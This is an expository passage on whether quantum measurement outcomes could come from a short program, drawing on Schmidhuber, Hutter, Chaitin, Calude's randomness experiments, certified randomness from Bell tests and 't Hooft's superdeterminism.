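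Dropping part of the quantum state, as Aguirre and Tegmark do, is hard to justify. For any large finite N, the dropped part contains almost all of the 2^N patterns, and counting observers equally across all the patterns gives 50% ones instead of 90%. Aguirre and Tegmark acknowledge that they replace the Born rule with another assumption, that two states are the same if their difference has zero size. That size is itself a sum of squared amplitudes. Randall objects that proofs of this type seem suspicious because their result holds at infinity but not even approximately for very large finite numbers.

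UDASSA adds another complication because it gives laboratories unequal weight. Suppose that the laboratory with the shortest address has a quarter of the total weight and the rest is spread evenly over a great many others. In branches where that laboratory finds a 1, observers who see a 1 have 92.5% of the weight. In branches where it finds a 0, they have 67.5%. The branches are therefore not interchangeable. Averaging over them using Born weights brings the share back to 90%, but the program then needs a rule for weighting branches, which the infinite universe was supposed to make unnecessary.

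## Whether quantum randomness could come from a short program

Collapse theories, many-worlds and pilot-wave theory all need the same number of bits to specify an observer's measurement results, provided that no description of the results is shorter than the results themselves. If a short program generated the results, the million digits in the photon notebook might take only a few hundred bits to specify.

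### A universe with a built-in generator

Schmidhuber thinks our universe is probably of this kind. He describes a universe's history as a series of states that begins with the Big Bang. An algorithm computes each state from the previous one and some extra digits, which he calls noise. In our universe, the algorithm might be a discrete version of the Schrödinger equation, where the noise determines the outcome of each collapse. If a pseudorandom generator supplies the noise, the whole history has a finite description.

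His main reason is a preference for simple explanations. A truly random string has no compact explanation, so a theory that relies on one leaves part of the world unexplained. He also argues that quantum physics does not rule out a generator, because the uncertainty principle limits what we can measure, but a predictable process could still produce the results.

He used the Speed Prior, which favours fast generators as well as short ones, to predict that the decay times of widely separated neutrons should follow a common pattern. He predicted the same for the results of measurements on entangled particles, which stay correlated at a distance. He urged physicists to re-examine both kinds of data, and suggested that nobody had found a pattern because nobody had looked systematically. He expected the generator to be simple but not trivial, since a universe with too obvious a pattern might not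 have produced observers like us.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that such a pattern could be hard to find. The rule behind the numbers from 1 to 100 is obvious when they are all listed in order, but not when only 7, 19, 54 and 57 remain. Physicists likewise record very few of the quantum events around them. The generator might also be tied to the rest of physics in a way that prevents anyone inside the universe from discovering it. Nobody can say in advance how long a search would take, so a failed search would not refute his hypothesis.

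### The digits of π

Hutter uses π in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* to show how we could use description length to choose between a generator and chance. His example is a record that begins 11001001000011111101, the first digits of π in binary. The fair-coin hypothesis is very short but needs one noise bit for every digit, while a program for π is somewhat longer but needs none.

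Suppose the fair coin takes 12 bits, as before, and the π program takes 200 (another invented figure). A record of n digits then takes 12 + n bits in total with the fair coin and 200 with the π program, so the π program is shorter once the record has more than 188 digits. At 288 digits it is 100 bits shorter, which makes it about 10^30 times as probable. By the counting argument, fair coin flips would almost never match the output of a program this short.

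Hutter points out that if we found such a generator for quantum events, we could instantly predict all of them. He also says that believing in true noise "may be an unscientific position", citing an argument in his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

The π example supports the more moderate claim that failing to find a short description of a record doesn't establish that the record is truly random. This is a good reason to keep looking for one, but it doesn't make a generator probable. The universal prior already includes both the generator and the fair coin. A generator's odds against the fair coin double with each bit it predicts correctly and fall to zero at its first error.

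### Which programs could use the generator

Suppose one 400-bit generator, including its seed, determines the outcomes of all quantum events. With Hutter's lower estimate of 16,000 bits for physics and his 111 bits for a person, the universe program and address take about 16,500 bits. They reproduce the million photon results and every other quantum event without any noise bits. A local predictor that treats the photons as fair flips needs a million bits for the notebook alone.

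| | True randomness | One short generator |
|---|---|---|
| Universe plus address | laws + address + visible noise | laws + address + generator |
| Local predictor | predictor + visible noise | predictor + visible noise, unless it can reproduce the generator's state |

The local predictor needs more than a copy of the generator's 400 bits, because it also has to identify which of the generator's digits reach the observer. If the generator supplies digits to all the quantum events in the universe in turn, an immense number of other events use its digits between one photon and the next. That number depends on what is happening in distant stars, so the predictor would have to simulate them. If the generator instead calculated each result from the event's position and time, the predictor could ignore the stars, but it would need those coordinates exactly, and hence a very detailed model of the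 apparatus.

True randomness therefore removes an advantage that a universe program could have had. It does not give the local predictor an advantage, because the visible noise bits appear in both totals and the unseen ones cancel. If one bit in a thousand of a lifetime's data were quantum noise, a short program that generated the noise would save the universe program about 2.5 × 10^13 bits.

### Why nobody can prove that a record is random

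The photon record is compressible if a program shorter than the record prints it. Running every shorter program can find such a program if there is one, but it can't establish that there is none, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all.

Landsman (2020), in *Indeterminism and Undecidability*, draws on a stronger result by Chaitin. Infinitely many strings are incompressible, but any given system of mathematical axioms can prove this for only finitely many of them. To see why, suppose a system could prove that a particular string has a complexity of over a million bits. A program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves such a statement, and print the string it is about. If the axioms and the search instructions took 10,000 bits, this 10,000-bit program would print a string that had been proved to need more than a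 million. A system that proves only true statements therefore contains no such proof.

It is easier in principle to find a program that generates the digits than to rule one out. *Implications of computer science principles for quantum physics* (Bendersky, de la Torre and colleagues, 2014) describes a search that runs more and more programs for longer and longer. For a fixed number k, it stops when a program of ℓ bits reproduces the first kℓ digits of the record. If the digits come from a program, the search eventually stops. If they come from a fair coin, each program of ℓ bits has a chance of 2^(−kℓ) of matching them, and there are at most 2^ℓ such programs. For k = 21, the total chance of a false alarm is about one in a million. A modified version of the search still works when errors have flipped up to about 21% of the digits.

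This search is hopelessly slow, because there are more 400-bit programs than Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations for the observable universe. Yet 400 bits would add only 2.5% to Hutter's lower estimate for physics. A generator could therefore add very little to the length of a universe program and still be far too long to find by exhaustive search, though someone with a good idea of its form might find it much sooner.

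### Tests on quantum-generated strings

Standard randomness tests look for statistical patterns, such as too many 1s or too many repeated blocks. Quantum devices generally do well on them. *Quantum Random Number Generator (QRNG)* (2025), for example, reports that a laboratory device passed all the tests in a widely used collection on a 50 GB file. But passing doesn't rule out a short program. Abbott, Calude and colleagues point out in *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (2018) that a box printing the binary digits of π from the ten-billionth onward would also pass. Nor is failing a test evidence of a short program, because a biased coin can be truly random. One commercial quantum device passed on 1,000 samples of a million bits, but a sample of 2^32 bits (about four billion) revealed a slight bias.

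Calude and his co-workers have tried to test for computability more directly. *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability* (Calude, Dinneen and colleagues, 2010) reported evidence that no algorithm could reproduce quantum randomness exactly. Later experiments give weaker support for this.

These experiments use the random digits to check whether numbers are prime. The Solovay–Strassen test picks smaller numbers at random and uses each in an arithmetical check on the number being tested. A number that is not prime fails the check for at least half of the possible picks, while a prime passes for all of them. Chaitin and Jacob Schwartz proved that picks from a long enough incompressible string always give the right answer. Strings from a quantum device might therefore perform differently from strings that a short program produces.

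Abbott and colleagues compared 80 strings of 2^26 bits (about 67 million) from each of six sources: a superconducting quantum device, four software generators and the digits of π. They used four versions of the primality test, three of them on all 246,683 Carmichael numbers of up to 16 digits, which are not prime but pass a simpler test for primes. Two versions showed no significant differences between the sources. In another, the quantum strings did better than most of the others. But when the researchers swapped the 0s and 1s, which can't affect whether a program could produce a string, the quantum strings did worse by the same amount, so the difference probably came from the device's bias. The remaining version, which used only odd composite numbers below 50, gave ambiguous results.

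A later experiment found a clearer difference. In *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?*, Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues (2023) applied this last version to ten strings of 2^32 bits from a quantum device and ten from each of two software generators. They counted how often a whole set of picks failed to expose a composite number. For the number 9, the quantum strings averaged 536 failures, and the strings from the two software generators averaged about 266 and 260. For 15, the averages were 132 for the quantum strings and 60 and 58 for the software. A statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0047, just under their threshold of 0.005. They interpret the result as experimental evidence of incomputability.

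This interpretation is doubtful. Each failure violates the theorem about incompressible strings, so on a simple reading the quantum strings did worse. Agüero Trejo and colleagues argue that better randomness gives more varied picks and so more chances to find failures. But bias could also explain the result. For the number 9, the test reads the string in blocks of three bits, and only the blocks 000 and 111 fail to show that 9 is composite. A bias towards either digit makes these blocks more common, and because a failure requires about a dozen of them in a row, a bias of 57 to 43 would double the number of failures. A tendency for neighbouring bits to agree could have the same effect. The paper reports no check for either flaw. Even if neither caused the difference, it would only distinguish the device from two particular programs.

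The theoretical argument for incomputability also depends on assumptions. The device measures a system with three possible values, and by the Kochen–Specker theorem, the results of such measurements can't all exist in advance if each is independent of what else the experimenter measures at the same time. Agüero Trejo and colleagues add the principle that if repeated measurements produced a computable sequence, the results would have existed in advance. Someone who believes in a universal generator can reject this principle or the assumption of independence, for example by letting the generator take the whole experimental arrangement into account.

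### Bell tests and certified randomness

Quantum theory breaks the limit of 2 in the Bell experiment described earlier. Landsman lists four assumptions that therefore can't all be true:

- Something determines every result in advance.
- The Born rule gives the right probabilities.
- Neither person's results depend on the other's distant setting.
- The settings are independent of each other and of whatever determines the results.

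A universe program can drop the third assumption with little or no added length, because it can use both settings before it produces either result. It could compute the quantum state, calculate the Born probabilities for each pair of results, and use the generator's next digits to choose a pair. The results would then exceed the limit of 2, as they do in experiments. Bell tests therefore rule out a separate generator inside each particle, but not a single generator for the whole universe. Schmidhuber expected the hidden patterns to be nonlocal.

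Physicists now use Bell tests to certify random numbers for public use. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes one such service in Boulder, Colorado. A laser source sends pairs of entangled photons to two stations about 110 metres apart. While the photons are in flight, a hardware random number generator at each station selects one of two measurement settings. Each station records its result before light could carry the other station's setting to it.

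Each run takes a minute and includes 15 million trials. The computers then try to certify at least 820 bits of unpredictability, meaning that even someone who knew the settings could guess the full record with a probability of at most about 2^(−820). On average, the experiment reached this threshold in about 11 seconds, which works out to roughly 3,300 trials per certified bit. Further processing produces 512 almost perfectly uniform bits, with an error bound of 2^(−64). In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 runs succeeded.

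This is much stronger evidence of unpredictability than a statistical test, because it doesn't depend on a detailed model of the source. No eavesdropper could have predicted the bits if, as Kavuri and colleagues assume, no signal travels faster than light, the settings are independent of the devices, and the clocks, distances and recorders are reliable. But if one short program generated every quantum event, it would also generate the settings and could use both settings to determine the results. The certified bits could then have a short description even though nobody inside the universe could predict them.

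*An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) contains another theorem with the same limitation. If the measurement settings are incompressible and no signalling is possible, certain quantum experiments must produce results that are uncomputable even given the settings. In a universe that runs on a short program, the settings are compressible too, so the theorem doesn't apply. Experimenters can't avoid the problem by having an ordinary algorithm choose the settings. Bendersky and colleagues showed in 2014 that a device could eventually learn such an algorithm, predict the settings and fake a Bell violation.

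### Could a computable universe prevent signalling?

The most direct theoretical challenge to a universal generator also involves learning a program. In *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016) consider two boxes whose results follow a fixed algorithm. To violate Bell's limit, at least one box's results must repeatedly depend on the other box's setting. Suppose Bob's results depend on Alice's setting. If Bob knew the algorithm, he could often work out her setting from his result, so Alice could use her settings to send him a message.

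Bob doesn't know the algorithm, but he can learn it if he has an upper limit on its running time. He lists all the programs that meet the limit and uses the first one that fits his data, moving down the list whenever a program makes a mistake. After finitely many mistakes, he reaches a program that makes no more. Alice and Bob use some rounds for learning, with settings agreed in advance, and the others for sending the message. A program sets this schedule, which is too complicated for the boxes' algorithm to predict. If the whole process took a year, the message would travel faster than light between people more than a light year apart.

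Bendersky and colleagues conclude that if such signals are impossible, nature must contain truly unpredictable processes. A defender of a generator can accept the theorem and say that signalling is possible in principle but not in practice, because the theorem gives no advance limit on how long Bob will need. With a 400-bit generator, he might have to examine more programs than the observable universe could ever run. Bendersky and colleagues justify the limit on running time by the number of operations a given mass can perform per second, but that justification need not apply to a machine that runs the universe from outside.

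Their theorem also doesn't refute pilot-wave theory, because its starting positions are random and unknowable.

### Superdeterminism

The physicist Gerard 't Hooft keeps determinism and drops the assumption that the measurement settings are independent. In this view, called superdeterminism, the laws that determine the results also determine what the experimenters choose to measure. 't Hooft notes in *The Cellular Automaton Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2014) that Bell dismissed this way around his theorem as "absurd".

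The extra description length depends on how the settings and results become linked. Suppose a trial counts as a success if the two results are opposite when both settings are 1 and equal otherwise. With independent settings, instructions from a common source succeed in at most 75% of trials on average, while quantum theory allows about 85.4%. If the success rate is 85.4%, a code designed for 75% uses about 0.046 more bits per trial than necessary, or 46,000 bits over a million trials, which is almost three times Hutter's lower estimate for all of physics.

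If the link between experimenters' choices and the particles they measure depended on specially chosen starting conditions, a superdeterministic program would need extra bits to specify those conditions, and more for every further trial. If a general law produced the link, only the length of that law would add to the program. 't Hooft argues that the link requires no conspiracy, because the experimenters' choices follow from the same laws and initial state as everything else.

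't Hooft (2021), in *Explicit construction of Local Hidden Variables for any quantum theory*, gives a recipe for imitating any quantum system. Each point in space has a hidden variable that cycles rapidly through its values. When the variables at two neighbouring points reach certain values at the same moment, the system jumps from one state to another. The variables change too fast for anyone to observe, so 't Hooft assumes that all their values are equally probable. The visible states then follow the Schrödinger equation to any desired accuracy.

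Landsman argues that deterministic hidden-variable theories face a dilemma. If the theory specifies the hidden variables for every run of an experiment, it also specifies the results, which then can't have the incompressibility that the Born rule predicts for almost every infinite sequence. If it doesn't specify them, they must come from an outside source of randomness, which defeats the purpose of a deterministic theory. He concludes that no deterministic theory is fully compatible with quantum mechanics, but he accepts that experiments could hardly refute one, because nobody can identify which strings are random. Someone who believes in a generator can choose the first option. They would have to give up incompressibility, but could keep every statistical prediction that physicists have been able to check.

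If the clock hands start in random positions, specifying an arrangement that leads to the observer's photon record takes a million bits, just as it does for the starting positions in pilot-wave theory. To save those bits, the hands would have to start in an arrangement with a short description, such as all pointing the same way. 't Hooft gives the hands cycles whose lengths have no common factors, so any two of them eventually pass through every combination of positions. A simple start might well produce results that look random, and the clocks would then be a pseudorandom generator of the kind Schmidhuber proposed. But 't Hooft's derivation assumes evenly distributed positions and doesn't show that a simple start would give the Born rule's frequencies.
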